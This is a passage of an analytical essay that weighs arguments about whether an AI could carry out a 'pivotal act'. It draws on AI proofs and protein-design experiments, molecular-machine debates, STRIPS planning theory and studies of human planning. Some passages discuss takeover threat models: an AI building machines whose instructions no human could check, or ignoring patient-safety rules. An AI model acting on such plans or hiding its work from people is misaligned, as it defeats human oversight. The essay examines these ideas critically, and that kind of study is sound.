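Shah was right about the extra computation. Leading models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is an extreme example. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about ninety years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents working together proved that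 it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents took 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

The agents built on existing work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces their approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who constructed solutions with infinite speeds by adding together infinitely many well-behaved layers. The outside force in their solutions stopped being smooth once they combined the layers, and the remaining step was to keep it smooth. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's staff also gave them a solution that other agents had found for fluids without viscosity, and passed useful ideas between groups of agents.

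Even OpenAI isn't entirely sure what the model had learned in training, which makes it harder to judge what the model can discover. A rival team had used OpenAI's products in unpublished work on related problems. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work. The company thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the team's use of OpenAI's products helped to improve its models, but says it cannot rule this out.

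Yudkowsky was wrong to expect that successors of GPT-4 would never produce important new work by reasoning in writing. His narrower claim about systems that learn only from text and human ratings remains untested. Today's leading models also learn by reinforcement, which rewards them for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. They write programs, run them and learn from the results. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it trained the model that found the proof.

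Yudkowsky had also said that relatively small changes in architecture, meaning how the parts of a network fit together, might produce a system that did learn the deep patterns, even if its makers still called it GPT-5. He expected such a system to be dangerous in the same way as Living Zero. But as far as outsiders can tell, training methods have changed more than architecture since 2021, so his caveat only loosely fits what happened. Shah's prediction that text alone would get there slowly hasn't had a clean test either, because no leading company kept to text alone long enough to find out.

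Navier–Stokes is also an easy case in one respect, because a proof about an idealised fluid requires no facts about real ones. The equations treat a fluid as continuous at every scale, while real fluids consist of molecules. For this reason, Quanta Magazine reports, the result has no immediate practical consequences. Yudkowsky's doubts were about science and engineering, where getting the equations right is not enough. The proof is strong evidence that models can reach new results by reasoning, but very little evidence that they can predict what would happen in a laboratory or a government ministry.

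### Whether a mathematical AI would stay ignorant of the world

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who used to work at MIRI, argues that an AI built to make use of this gap, by solving abstract problems and knowing nothing else, might not stay ignorant. Its computing power is limited, so it does better if it concentrates on the sorts of problem it is likely to get, and working out where the problems come from helps it predict these. Similarly, students who notice that exam answers are nearly always tidy fractions can improve their marks, although they have learned about examiners rather than algebra. Taylor suggests that a sufficiently capable AI reasoning in this way would infer some kind of physical world behind its problems.

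The argument works better for some tasks than for others. An AI has to learn something about people to write the best caption for a photograph, because that depends on how people describe photographs. The answer to a multiplication doesn't depend on who asks, and Taylor acknowledges that the effect might not appear where a simple general method solves the problem, as in arithmetic. Taylor also acknowledges that what counts as a correct proof doesn't depend on who set the question. Taylor is fairly confident that reasoning about consequences helps with hard problems, but less confident that solving abstract problems leads an AI to model the world. Whether it does depends on the AI's ability, how much its data reveals about the world, and whether the developers take steps to prevent it.

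An AI could also infer that a world exists and still know far too little to act in it. From a large collection of problems, it might learn that the people who set them count in tens, and perhaps even guess that they have ten fingers, but it wouldn't learn where they keep their data centres. Today's models hardly need to make such inferences, since they learn about the world from their training text. A developer who wanted an AI that knew mathematics but little about the world would have to train one from scratch on something like formal proofs, and do without the general models that have produced the most striking results.

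### Where reasoning has to wait for an experiment

Biology is a harder test of what an AI can learn by thinking. Axios's *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reported that AI had advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because progress depends on laboratory work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes an attempt to do more of the work by reasoning and writing code.

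The researchers gave GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and marked where a new protein should attach. The model wrote programs that designed small proteins to fit. Specialised biology models then worked out the amino acids for each design and helped choose the candidates. A partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 of them and found signs of binding in 35 (10.9%).

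If each design independently had a 10.9% chance of binding, the chance that at least one of twenty would bind would be 1 − (1 − 0.109)²⁰, or about 90%. A small laboratory can test twenty designs, so an AI that is wrong nine times out of ten could still be very useful.

However, the success rate varied widely between targets. *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號*, a Taiwanese news report (羅, 2026), lists the successes for each target. If each target had about the same number of designs, its success rate and the chance of at least one binder in twenty designs would be roughly as follows.

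| Target protein | Designs that bound | Estimated success rate | At least one binder in 20 designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 | 28% | 99.9% |
| VEGF-A | 8 | 12% | 93% |
| PD-L1 | 5 | 8% | 80% |
| IL-7Rα | 3 | 5% | 61% |
| TrkA | 1 | 2% | 27% |

For a target picked at random from these five, the chance is about 72% rather than 90%. For TrkA, a laboratory would need around 150 designs to have a 90% chance of success, but that estimate is very rough because it is based on only one binder.

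Specialised models have done better. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), cites a 19% success rate from the original paper on one of them, RFdiffusion. *Latent-X* (2025) reports success rates between 10% and 64% for another model's small binding proteins. The teams chose different targets, so these figures don't rank the models precisely. GPT-6.2 also did much better when its reasoning stayed close to something people had already tested. In a second experiment, it rewrote the binding loops of known antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 new versions, or 70%, still bound.

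Binding is also only a first step, and 羅 points out that nobody has yet shown that the new proteins leave other molecules alone, remain stable, have the intended effect in the body or are safe. For a drug, answering such questions can take years. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug it developed with generative AI for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Phase 3 is the large test that usually comes before approval. The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, and treatment lasts 52 weeks, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). The results therefore cannot come until a year after the last patient joins, and the drug had already been through earlier trials.

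Some of this delay comes from rules that protect patients, which an AI that didn't care about patients could ignore. But much of it comes from how slowly the disease progresses. The trial measures how quickly patients lose the ability to breathe out forcefully, and the researchers chose to follow that decline for a year because it is slow.

The number of experiments that must happen one after another therefore matters more than the total number. If a round of protein tests takes two weeks, an AI could run about fifty rounds in Yudkowsky's window of at most two years, using the results of each to design the next. It could run only one trial like rentosertib's in that time. Ten thousand agents could make better use of each result, but the patients' lungs would take just as long to change.

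### The dispute over molecular machines

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a powerful act relies heavily on reasoning. An AI designs proteins that work as tiny factories, and these build tougher machines that assemble materials molecule by molecule. The instructions would be so long that no human could check what all of them were for. Shah wanted to know how people had come to build such an AI and why its goals were bad, but he did not object to this account of what it would do.

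There are good reasons to think an AI could work out most of what it needs by reasoning. Physicists know the laws that govern ordinary molecules very well, and every living cell contains machines that assemble molecules. An AI could also learn from decades of published measurements without repeating them. The protein results also support this view, since about a tenth of the designs bound to their targets in the first round of laboratory tests. But the specialised models that helped with those designs had learned from proteins that people had studied in laboratories, so this success also depended on earlier experiments.

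Sceptics can reply that an AI could know the laws without being able to calculate what they imply. Nobody can calculate exactly how thousands of atoms will move in water, so designers use approximations, and an error that hardly matters in one part can stop a machine that has many parts. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, about an earlier protein model, says that tests done only on a computer are often of limited value. 凤凰网 reports that the company's newest internal model beat RFdiffusion by 43.7% to 27.8% on a computer benchmark for protein design, but laboratory tests have yet to confirm that lead.

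Suppose a machine has five new joints, and each design for a joint has the 10.9% chance of working given above. If the AI can test only complete machines, about one in 65,000 will work. If it can test the joints separately, with twenty designs for each, it has a 59% chance of finding a working version of all five. With forty designs for each, the chance rises to 95%, and that takes only two hundred small tests. These figures are optimistic, because parts that work separately may still fail together. Still, they suggest that an AI with access to a laboratory could succeed with unreliable designs, while an AI that had to get the whole machine right without testing would need to be far more accurate.

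Yudkowsky himself gave the sceptics one of their better arguments. In his debate with Shah, he compared alignment to rocketry, where the first few rockets explode even after careful design because the forces are large compared with the strength of the materials and engineers' mistakes hardly ever work in their favour. A first molecular machine seems likely to face much the same problem. He could answer that the AI would understand molecules far better than early engineers understood rockets, although those engineers gained much of their understanding from the rockets that exploded.

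The two sides mainly disagree about how many rounds of testing a very capable AI would need, and people could measure this. Evaluators could give each new generation of models the same harmless design task, such as a protein that changes shape when light falls on it, and count the rounds until a design works. If the number kept falling towards one, Yudkowsky's view would become much more plausible. If it levelled off at ten or twenty, an AI would need a laboratory and a lot of time, and people would have more chances to notice what it was building.

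## How planning backward from a goal and forward from known facts works

Premise 3 is that an AI able to perform a pivotal act plans by chaining both backward from its goal and forward from known facts. Computer scientists have turned both methods into exact procedures and proved a good deal about what each can do.

### States, actions and steps

Most of the theory uses a notation that *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) introduced for a program that planned a robot's movements. In the simplified version that later researchers use, a state is a set of facts, and anything not in the set is taken to be false. An action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and lists of the facts it adds and deletes. A planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and the available actions. The goal is also a set of facts, and a plan succeeds if it leads to a state that contains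 all of them, whatever else is true there.

Suppose a hospital has lost its mains electricity. Its backup generator has an empty tank, and a lorry at a depot could bring fuel. There are five possible actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | lorry at depot | fuel in lorry | nothing |
| Drive | lorry at depot | lorry at hospital | lorry at depot |
| Fill | lorry at hospital, fuel in lorry | generator fuelled | fuel in lorry |
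| Start | generator fuelled | generator running | nothing |
| Switch | generator running, switch on mains | power on | switch on mains |

The initial state is {lorry at depot, switch on mains} and the goal is {power on}.

A forward step takes any action whose preconditions are all in the current state *s* and works out the next state:

*s*′ = (*s* − deleted facts) + added facts

At the start, the planner can choose Load or Drive. Drive leads to {lorry at hospital, switch on mains}, which is a dead end because the lorry is empty and no action takes it back to the depot. Load leads to {lorry at depot, fuel in lorry, switch on mains}, and from there Drive, Fill, Start and Switch restore the power.

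A backward step starts from a goal *g* and asks what would have to be true just before some action for that action to achieve it. The answer is a new subgoal:

*g*′ = (*g* − added facts) + preconditions

Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, give two conditions for this step. The action must be relevant, meaning it adds at least one fact in *g*, and consistent, meaning it deletes no fact in *g*.

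Only Switch adds "power on", so the first subgoal is {generator running, switch on mains}. Going back through Start gives {generator fuelled, switch on mains}, and going back through Fill gives {lorry at hospital, fuel in lorry, switch on mains}. Either Drive or Load could come just before Fill. If the planner picks Load, the subgoal becomes {lorry at hospital, lorry at depot, switch on mains}, which requires the lorry to be in two places. The search gets no further, because nothing adds "lorry at depot" and Drive would delete it. If the planner picks Drive instead and then Load, it arrives at {lorry at depot, switch on mains}, which is the initial state.

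The next table compares the two searches. The forward search fills in its column from the top down, and the backward search from the bottom up.

| Point in the plan | State (forward search) | Subgoal (backward search) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | lorry at depot, switch on mains | lorry at depot, switch on mains |
| After Load | lorry at depot, fuel in lorry, switch on mains | lorry at depot, fuel in lorry, switch on mains |
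| After Drive | lorry at hospital, fuel in lorry, switch on mains | lorry at hospital, fuel in lorry, switch on mains |
| After Fill | lorry at hospital, generator fuelled, switch on mains | generator fuelled, switch on mains |
| After Start | lorry at hospital, generator fuelled, generator running, switch on mains | generator running, switch on mains |
| After Switch | lorry at hospital, generator fuelled, generator running, power on | power on |

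The two searches meet when the forward search reaches a state containing every fact in one of the backward search's subgoals. Here, two forward steps and three backward steps both lead to the row "After Drive". The whole plan combines Load and Drive from the forward search with Fill, Start and Switch from the backward search.

The columns differ lower down because a state describes everything, while a subgoal lists only what the rest of the plan needs. The example has seven facts, each true or false, which gives 128 combinations. The subgoal {generator fuelled, switch on mains} covers 32 of these, including some in which the lorry is at the hospital and some in which it isn't. Backward search can therefore ignore the lorry once the tank is full. Forward search can't, but it considers only the states that the actions can produce, and this problem has just seven of them.

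The subgoal column is also useful while carrying out the plan. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recall in *STRIPS, a retrospective* that they computed lists like it for their robot, Shakey, so that it could check after each action whether the rest of the plan would still work.

### What logicians mean by sound and complete

A planning method is sound, in the logical sense, if every plan it returns solves the problem as described. It is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Both forward and backward search are sound and complete if they try every option.

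The textbook *Automated Planning* proves, in its chapter *State-Space Planning*, that forward search returns only plans that work and will find one if one exists. The planner starts with an empty plan and the initial state. Whenever it adds an action to the plan, it updates the state to the result of that action. The state is therefore always the one that the plan so far would produce, and the planner stops only when this state contains the goal, so any plan it returns works. If a working plan exists, its first action is possible at the start, and each later action is possible after the one before it, so a planner that tries every possible action at each step will eventually find that plan. The proof for backward search is similar but starts from the goal.

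The soundness of backward search depends on the rule against deleting part of the goal. Suppose the planner ignored this rule when it reached the impossible subgoal with the lorry in two places. It could then go back through Drive to {lorry at depot, switch on mains} and would return the plan Drive, Load, Fill, Start, Switch. That plan fails because the lorry leaves the depot empty and is no longer there to be loaded. By contrast, Suda (2013) explains in *Duality in STRIPS planning* that dropping the relevance rule makes the search less efficient but does not lead to wrong plans, because an irrelevant action never reduces what the planner has left to achieve.

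A program that follows one path as far as it goes can also plan to drive a lorry back and forth for ever. If it abandons any path that returns to an earlier state, every path ends, because there are finitely many states, and the program will find a plan if one exists. A backward planner can likewise abandon a subgoal that contains all the facts of an earlier subgoal, because the later one is at least as hard to achieve.

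Both guarantees depend on how accurate the world model is. If the depot has the wrong kind of fuel, a sound planner still returns the five-step plan, but the hospital will still have no power. If a nearby factory would lend its generator but that action isn't listed, a complete planner may report that no plan exists when one does. STRIPS also assumes that only the planner's own actions change anything, which is false when somebody is trying to stop the plan. So a proof that backward chaining is sound in this sense doesn't show that it is a sound model of how people or AI systems plan in the real world.

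### How much work two searches can save

Suppose a planner has ten options at each step and the goal is eight steps away. A search from one end has 10⁸, or 100 million, sequences of actions to consider. If one search goes four steps forward and another goes four steps backward, each has 10⁴ sequences to consider, for a total of 20,000. With *b* options a step and *d* steps, the number falls from *b^d* to 2*b*^(*d*/2). This reduction is the strongest mathematical reason to expect a capable planner to work from both ends. Textbooks and courses, including *Progression and Regression Search* (Helmert and Röger, 2023), teach this as a third kind of search, alongside forward and backward search.

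Real problems seldom give the full saving, partly because the two directions rarely offer the same number of options. In a set of block-stacking problems, Bonet and Geffner found that the average number of options per step ranged from 17 to 85 going forward and from 5 to 12 going backward. If a problem had 40 options per step going forward and 8 going backward, two searches that met in the middle of an eight-step plan would face about 2.6 million sequences. Meeting after three forward steps and five backward ones would cut this to about 97,000. A planner can get most of this benefit by always extending whichever search is smaller, but it still has to do far more work than the simple calculation suggests.

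Detecting that the two searches have met also takes computation. In the simple calculation, they end with up to 10,000 states and 10,000 subgoals, so comparing every pair takes up to 100 million checks. In Rubik's Cube, the goal is one complete arrangement, so a program can store the positions it has seen and look up an exact match. Looking up an exact match is not enough in planning, because a subgoal covers many states. Good indexing helps by an amount that depends on the problem.

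Backward search may also spend much of its time on impossible subgoals, like the one with the lorry in two places. Programs avoid some of these by finding pairs of facts that can never both be true, but Bonet and Geffner point out that finding every such pair is as hard as planning itself.

Finally, a planner that can estimate its distance from the goal doesn't have to search blindly. With perfect estimates, a forward planner would look at ten options at each of eight steps, or 80 in all, and a second search could hardly improve on that. For decades, combining such estimates with search from both ends gave disappointing results. Many researchers thought this was because the two searches passed each other without meeting. Kaindl and Kainz's *Bidirectional Heuristic Search Reconsidered* showed that this explanation was wrong and that newer versions could beat one-way search on some difficult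 problems. Searching from both ends therefore helps with some problems, but planning theory doesn't require it.

### Goals that get in each other's way

Most large goals have several parts, and planning for each part separately can fail. The best-known example is the Sussman anomaly. It is named after Gerald Sussman, whose 1973 thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, describes a program that got better at solving problems with practice.

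Three blocks are on a table. C is on top of A, and B is by itself. The goal is to have A on B and B on C, and the planner can move one block at a time, provided nothing is on top of that block. If it starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and A onto B, but then it has to take A off again to put B on C. If it starts with "B on C", it needs only one move, but A is now at the bottom of the pile, and the planner has to take the pile apart to free it.

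The best plan has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. It places the move that achieves one goal between the two moves that achieve the other. According to *State-Space Planning*, the original STRIPS method can't do this and needs at least five moves. STRIPS also can't find a plan to swap the values of two variables in a computer's memory. Copying the first value over the second destroys the second, so the program has to save a copy of the second value first.

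Full backward search can find this plan because it works on both goals at once. The last move must be A onto B. If it were B onto C, A would already have to be on B, but B can't be moved with a block on top of it. Two more backward steps lead to the initial state. STRIPS misses the plan because it works only on the preconditions of the action it chose last, and never reconsiders an action once that action's preconditions are true. These shortcuts make it much faster but incomplete. In the hospital example, a planner that took the same shortcuts might send the lorry off to achieve "lorry at hospital" and only then work on "fuel in lorry".

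In *Achieving Several Goals Simultaneously*, Waldinger (1981) proposes making a plan for one goal and then modifying it until it achieves the other too. In the blocks example, the planner takes the two-move plan for "A on B" and inserts "B onto C" between the two moves. Other researchers developed planners that leave the order of the actions open until a conflict forces a decision.

### How hard planning can get

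Even a method that handles interacting goals correctly may take impossibly long. Bylander (1991), in *Complexity Results for Planning*, proved that deciding whether a planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Complete" means that planning is at least as hard as anything else in the class. A method that solved every planning problem quickly could also be used to solve every other problem in PSPACE quickly, and nobody has found such a method.

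The result holds even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects, so simple actions don't make planning much easier. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) worked out which further restrictions make planning easy, and *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) still starts from this work.

Planning is difficult partly because a problem with a short description can require a very long plan. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves. Ten discs take 1,023 moves and thirty take more than a billion, although the description only has to include twenty more discs.

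Bylander's result concerns the hardest problems that the notation can express, so it doesn't show that no AI could plan anything as complicated as a pivotal act. People plan successfully every day without running into such problems. Hoffmann and Nebel observe in *The FF Planning System* that nearly all the standard test problems of their time have a quick way to find some plan, though not necessarily the shortest. The result does give a reason to doubt that any planner, however intelligent, could be fast at every problem, and some pivotal acts may be among the hard ones while others are not.

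### From means and ends to forward search

*Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes an early automatic planner, the General Problem Solver, which was also meant to imitate how people solve problems (*An Information Processing Perspective on Problem-Solving*). It used means-ends analysis, which compares the present situation with the goal and looks for an action that would reduce the difference. If that action isn't yet possible, its preconditions become the next subgoal.

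STRIPS applied this idea to Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. The program tried to prove from its current facts that the goal was already true. When the proof failed, it treated the unfinished part as the difference and looked for actions whose added facts would let the proof continue. Once it found one that was possible, it applied the action to its model and continued from the resulting state. Fikes and Nilsson wrote in 1971 that this combined many of the advantages of forward and backward search. When the program picked an action, it had not yet determined whether the action would come first, last or in the middle of the plan, which is close to what Shah described to Yudkowsky fifty years later.

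For a long time afterwards, most planners searched among unfinished plans rather than among states. In the mid-1990s, a program called Graphplan was much faster than its predecessors because it worked in two stages. It first worked forward to map which facts might be true after one step, two steps and so on, then searched backward from the goal through this map.

Plain forward search returned to prominence at a planning competition in 1998. Bonet and Geffner's program HSP solved 82 of the 140 problems in the first round. Its three rivals, all based on Graphplan or logical satisfiability, each solved 63 or 64. HSP was often slower, however, and in the second round it came second, solving 9 of 15 problems to the winner's 11. At the next competition, in 2000, Hoffmann and Nebel's forward planner FF outperformed every other fully automatic system. *Where “Ignoring Delete Lists” Works* (Hoffmann,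 2005) reports that by 2004, 12 of the 13 competing planners that were not required to find the shortest plan used related estimates. *AI Planning* (Helmert, 2008) lists one of the best planners for finding any working plan and one of the best for finding an optimal plan, and both search forward.

### Where the estimates come from

HSP estimates the distance from a state to the goal as if actions never deleted any facts. Each fact gets a score. A fact that is already true scores 0. Any other fact scores 1 plus the total score of the preconditions of an action that adds it, using the action with the lowest total. The estimate for the state is the sum of the scores of the facts in the goal.

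At the start of the hospital problem, the planner estimates that "fuel in lorry" and "lorry at hospital" each take 1 action. "Generator fuelled" needs both, and its estimate is 3. The estimate is 4 for "generator running" and 5 for "power on", which is the true length of the plan. If the planner tries Load, the estimate for the goal falls to 4. If it tries Drive, the estimate becomes infinite, because the lorry is no longer at the depot and nothing can put fuel in it. So the planner chooses Load, and repeating the calculation at each step leads it straight to the goal.

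The estimates can be too high or too low. Suppose the operating theatre has its own switch, which someone must also set to the generator. HSP adds 5 for each switch and gets 10, because it counts the fuel delivery and the generator twice, although six actions would be enough. FF avoids this by working out a plan for the simplified problem. It maps forward which facts could become true until all the goals appear, then sweeps backward once, picking actions that achieve the goals and then actions that achieve those actions' preconditions. It counts the actions it picks and gets the correct answer, 6. Assuming that no fact is ever deleted can also make an estimate too low. If an action spends money, for example, the money still counts as available for the next purchase.

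Hoffmann examined 30 families of test problems to learn why such crude estimates worked so well. In 24 of them, an ideal version of the estimate detects every dead end. In 12 of these, it also guides the search so reliably towards the goal that FF would always finish in a reasonable time. The success of forward search therefore depended partly on which problems researchers had chosen. It might work less well for a project with scarce resources and determined opponents.

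Bonet and Geffner built HSPr, which searches backward with the same kind of estimate as their forward planner HSP2. HSP2 spends over 80% of its time recalculating estimates for each new state, while HSPr calculates the estimate for each fact only once and can consider new possibilities six or seven times faster. HSPr took about a quarter of the time on problems about delivering packages. But in the Tower of Hanoi it could handle no more than five discs, while HSP2 handled all eight. Recalculating at every state corrected some of HSP2's mistakes, and HSPr lost time on impossible subgoals. On a set of three problems about changing tyres, HSPr solved one at first and all three once it had a better way to recognise such subgoals.

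Suda found that neither direction has a built-in advantage in the STRIPS notation. Every problem has a mirror image, in which the start and the goal swap places and each becomes the set of facts it used to leave out. Each action's preconditions and deleted facts also swap. Searching backward in the original takes the same steps as searching forward in the mirror image. FF solved 1,009 of 1,564 competition problems within three minutes each, but only 136 of their mirror images. After Suda adapted FF to the mirrored problems, it solved 695. On one set of 50 woodworking problems, the adapted program solved 44 by way of their mirror images, while the original FF solved 18 directly. So forward search mostly did better because the problems people write down tend to suit it, and because programmers had spent years tuning their planners to such problems.

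Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it means that a capable planner must build an explicit chain from each end. Forward search alone is sound and complete, and HSP calculates its estimates by working forward. But those estimates still bring information about the goal into the present choice. The planner loads the lorry before driving it only because the hospital will need fuel three steps later. Without such information, it would have to try actions blindly or already know the answer, and neither would work in a problem that is both large and new. If the premise means only that what an AI does now must depend on what its goal will require later, planning theory supports it well. This also means that finding no list of subgoals inside an AI would not show that it wasn't planning.

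## When planning backward from a goal fails

Planning programs such as STRIPS and HSP start with a complete list of actions, an exact goal, and a world in which nothing changes unless the program changes it. People hardly ever have all of that. When they do, as in a puzzle, backward chaining seems to describe how they plan fairly well.

In the sliding puzzle Rush Hour, a player frees a red car from a car park by moving other cars out of its way. Olieslagers, Bnaya and colleagues (2024), in *Backward reasoning through AND/OR trees to solve problems*, gave 42 people up to 70 of these puzzles. For each position, the researchers worked backward from the red car's exit, listing the cars in its way, then the cars blocking those, until they reached cars that could already move. Between 80% and 90% of the players' moves were on this list, a much larger share than if they had moved at random.

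The players also preferred short chains. In the model the researchers fitted to the moves, an average player had a 7% chance at each subgoal of giving up and moving at random, so a player would follow a chain past ten subgoals only about 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰).

Moves alone can't prove whether a player was planning backward or forward, because a player who imagined moves forward and kept the useful ones would often make the same choices. The rival model in the study was also rather weak, since it moved at random until it was near enough to find a solution.

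### Novices, experts and direction

The best-known finding about the direction of planning suggests that people plan backward less as they become more skilled. *Individual differences in solving physics problems* (Simon and Simon, 1978) analysed one expert and one novice thinking aloud as they solved simple motion problems. *Expert and Novice Performance in Solving Physics Problems* (Larkin, McDermott and colleagues, 1980) argued that novices tend to work backward from the unknown quantity, while experts work forward from the given ones.

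Hambrick (1998), summarising that paper, illustrates the difference with the problem of finding the speed *v* of a block when it reaches the bottom of a slope of length *l* and angle *x*, with a coefficient of friction *y*. A novice might start from *v*, remember that *v*² = 2*al*, notice that the acceleration *a* is missing, and look for an equation that supplies it. An expert sees a slope with friction, works out *a* = *g*(sin *x* − *y* cos *x*) straight away, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and uses it to find *v*. For a two-metre slope at 30° with *y* = 0.2, both get about 3.6 metres per second.

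This is weak evidence against premise 3, which says that a very capable AI chains backward as well as forward, because the problems were easy for the experts. Someone who has seen hundreds of blocks on slopes recognises what to calculate next and barely needs a plan. Textbook problems also tend to supply only the facts needed for the answer, so almost anything the expert calculates will be useful. Planning a pivotal act is more like working on a new research question, where a physicist could calculate thousands of things, most of them irrelevant, and would need some idea of the goal to choose among them.

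Backward planning is also a useful skill, not just an aid for beginners. *Investigating the Impact of Backward Strategy Learning in a Logic Tutor* (2022) describes training students to work backward in Deep Thought, a program that teaches logical proof. The paper reports that students could find the method difficult, but that learning it improved the subgoals they set and their problem solving.

People also switch between reasoning forward and backward to suit the problem. In the six experiments of *Humans adaptively deploy forward and backward prediction* (2024), 1,299 participants learned which emojis tended to follow which others, then chose actions that would lead to a rewarded emoji. They predicted backward when there were more possible futures than possible starting points, and forward when there were fewer. *Why people predict backward or forward*, an account of the study for general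 readers, compares predicting backward to tracing a paper maze from the exit, which is easier when the maze has many dead ends and one route out.

Planning backward can give a wrong answer even when it takes less computation. Suppose a learner has seen emoji A 90 times, followed by a trident 30% of the time, and emoji B only 10 times, followed by a trident 60% of the time. A came before 27 of the 33 tridents, so a learner who starts from the trident and asks what usually precedes it will pick A, although a trident is twice as likely to follow B. The researchers used this kind of bias to detect backward prediction.

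### Steps that nobody knows yet

A backward planner gets stuck when it reaches a subgoal that no known action achieves. The planner may then be tempted to assume that something will achieve it. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (Raemon, 2024) describes people doing this. In separate sessions, three young alignment researchers had to write a complete plan for a level of the puzzle game Baba Is You before making a move, and put a probability on each step.

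Each of them decided that the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and then gave that assumption a probability of about 70%. The assumption was false. They did the same thing on their second and third attempts, though one of them once went down to 60%, and all nine predictions were wrong. If those probabilities had been well calibrated and the predictions independent, all nine would fail about once in 38,000 times. Their Brier score was about 0.48, nearly twice as bad as answering 50% every time.

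This was an informal exercise with three people and no comparison group. A later group, which included more experienced people, did better. One person solved a level on the first attempt, and another failed but had expected to. A commenter pointed out that the assumption was more reasonable than it looks. Players know that every level has a solution, so if they have ruled out everything except one odd possibility, that possibility is probably true. These players wrongly thought they had ruled out everything else. The same reasoning is even riskier in research, where there may be no solution.

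Raemon's post also recommends backchaining, because many levels contain objects that are easy to play with but have nothing to do with winning. One commenter thought this contradicted the exercise. The commenter believed the players had tried to backchain, with bad results, and would have done better to play around with the level, which is closer to forward chaining. Raemon replied that the players had mostly been imagining moves forward and came up with the assumptions only after getting stuck.

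Nobody can tell which it was without a record of the players' thoughts, but in either case they came to believe something because their plan depended on it. That is a good sign that backchaining has failed, and planners can check for it by asking someone who hasn't seen the plan how likely the assumption is. Another commenter gave a clearer example of backchaining going wrong, in which a player had a detailed plan for the game's final level with one impossible obstacle in the middle. The player spent hours on it and eventually won by a completely different route.

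The commenters also disagreed about how widely the lesson applies. Raemon had applied it to plans for making AI safe, and the commenter who favoured playing around said it applied equally to arguments that AI will cause a disaster. Another commenter replied that plans are more fragile than doubts about them. If a plan needs ten parts to work and each has a 30% chance of failing, the plan succeeds only 2.8% of the time. This is a fair reply, but it also applies to an AI that plans a catastrophe in ten untested steps.

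Planners can still use the goal when they don't know the steps. "Find out what this object does" is a good subgoal, and players normally achieve it by pushing the object and watching. The exercise ruled that out, so it is better evidence against making complete plans in advance than against working back from a goal.

### Goals too vague to work back from

Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that governments do not and mostly cannot plan from an end state. He thought officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, try one of them, and adjust it when they see what happens. In the textbook account, officials instead rank their values first, then compare every policy that might serve those values and choose the best.

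Planning backward from a goal can fail because people often discover what they value only by choosing. A minister may be unable to say how much unemployment they would accept in exchange for lower inflation, but may still prefer one of two actual budgets. It can also fail because people can agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose, so requiring agreement on the goal first can block a policy that both sides support. In Lindblom's example, American liberals supported wider old-age insurance because they wanted stronger welfare programmes, while conservatives supported it because they hoped it would reduce unions' demands for private pensions.

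Yehezkel Dror, another political scientist, replied in 1964 that small steps work only when present policy is broadly satisfactory and neither the problems nor the available means change much. People who want a pivotal act believe the present course is not satisfactory at all. Some projects, such as a bridge, are also worthless until complete, so nobody would finish them by taking only steps that are improvements in themselves.

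According to Basso's *Planning, prospective memory, and decision-making* (2013), people's initial picture of a goal is accurate only in particular circumstances. Olieslagers and colleagues write that when planners know little about their goal, searching forward is an efficient way to look for a good outcome.

A goal is specific enough to plan backward from only if two people who support it can agree on whether a given outcome achieves it. They could easily disagree about "a large positive difference a billion years later", Arbital's definition of a pivotal act, but would probably agree about "nobody can run a large AI model until they replace the hardware". Someone must therefore turn the first kind of goal into the second before backward chaining can begin, and backward chaining provides no method for doing that well.

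An AI with an exact goal of its own would avoid much of Lindblom's problem, because it would not have to compromise with anyone about what the goal is. But an AI that tried to do what a large group of people wanted, when those people disagreed with each other, would face the whole problem.

### Other people's reactions

In the hospital example, the lorry does not change its route in response to the plan. When other people can respond, the best second step may depend on how they react to the first, so a single chain of steps is not enough.

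When working backward from a goal is hard, capable people can plan forward instead. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. Working backward would be hard in this game because there are many winning positions and the opponent's moves affect which of them a player can reach. The study found that a model which searches forward through both players' moves predicted people's choices well. The model fitted best when it searched four to six moves ahead, with the later moves only loosely planned.

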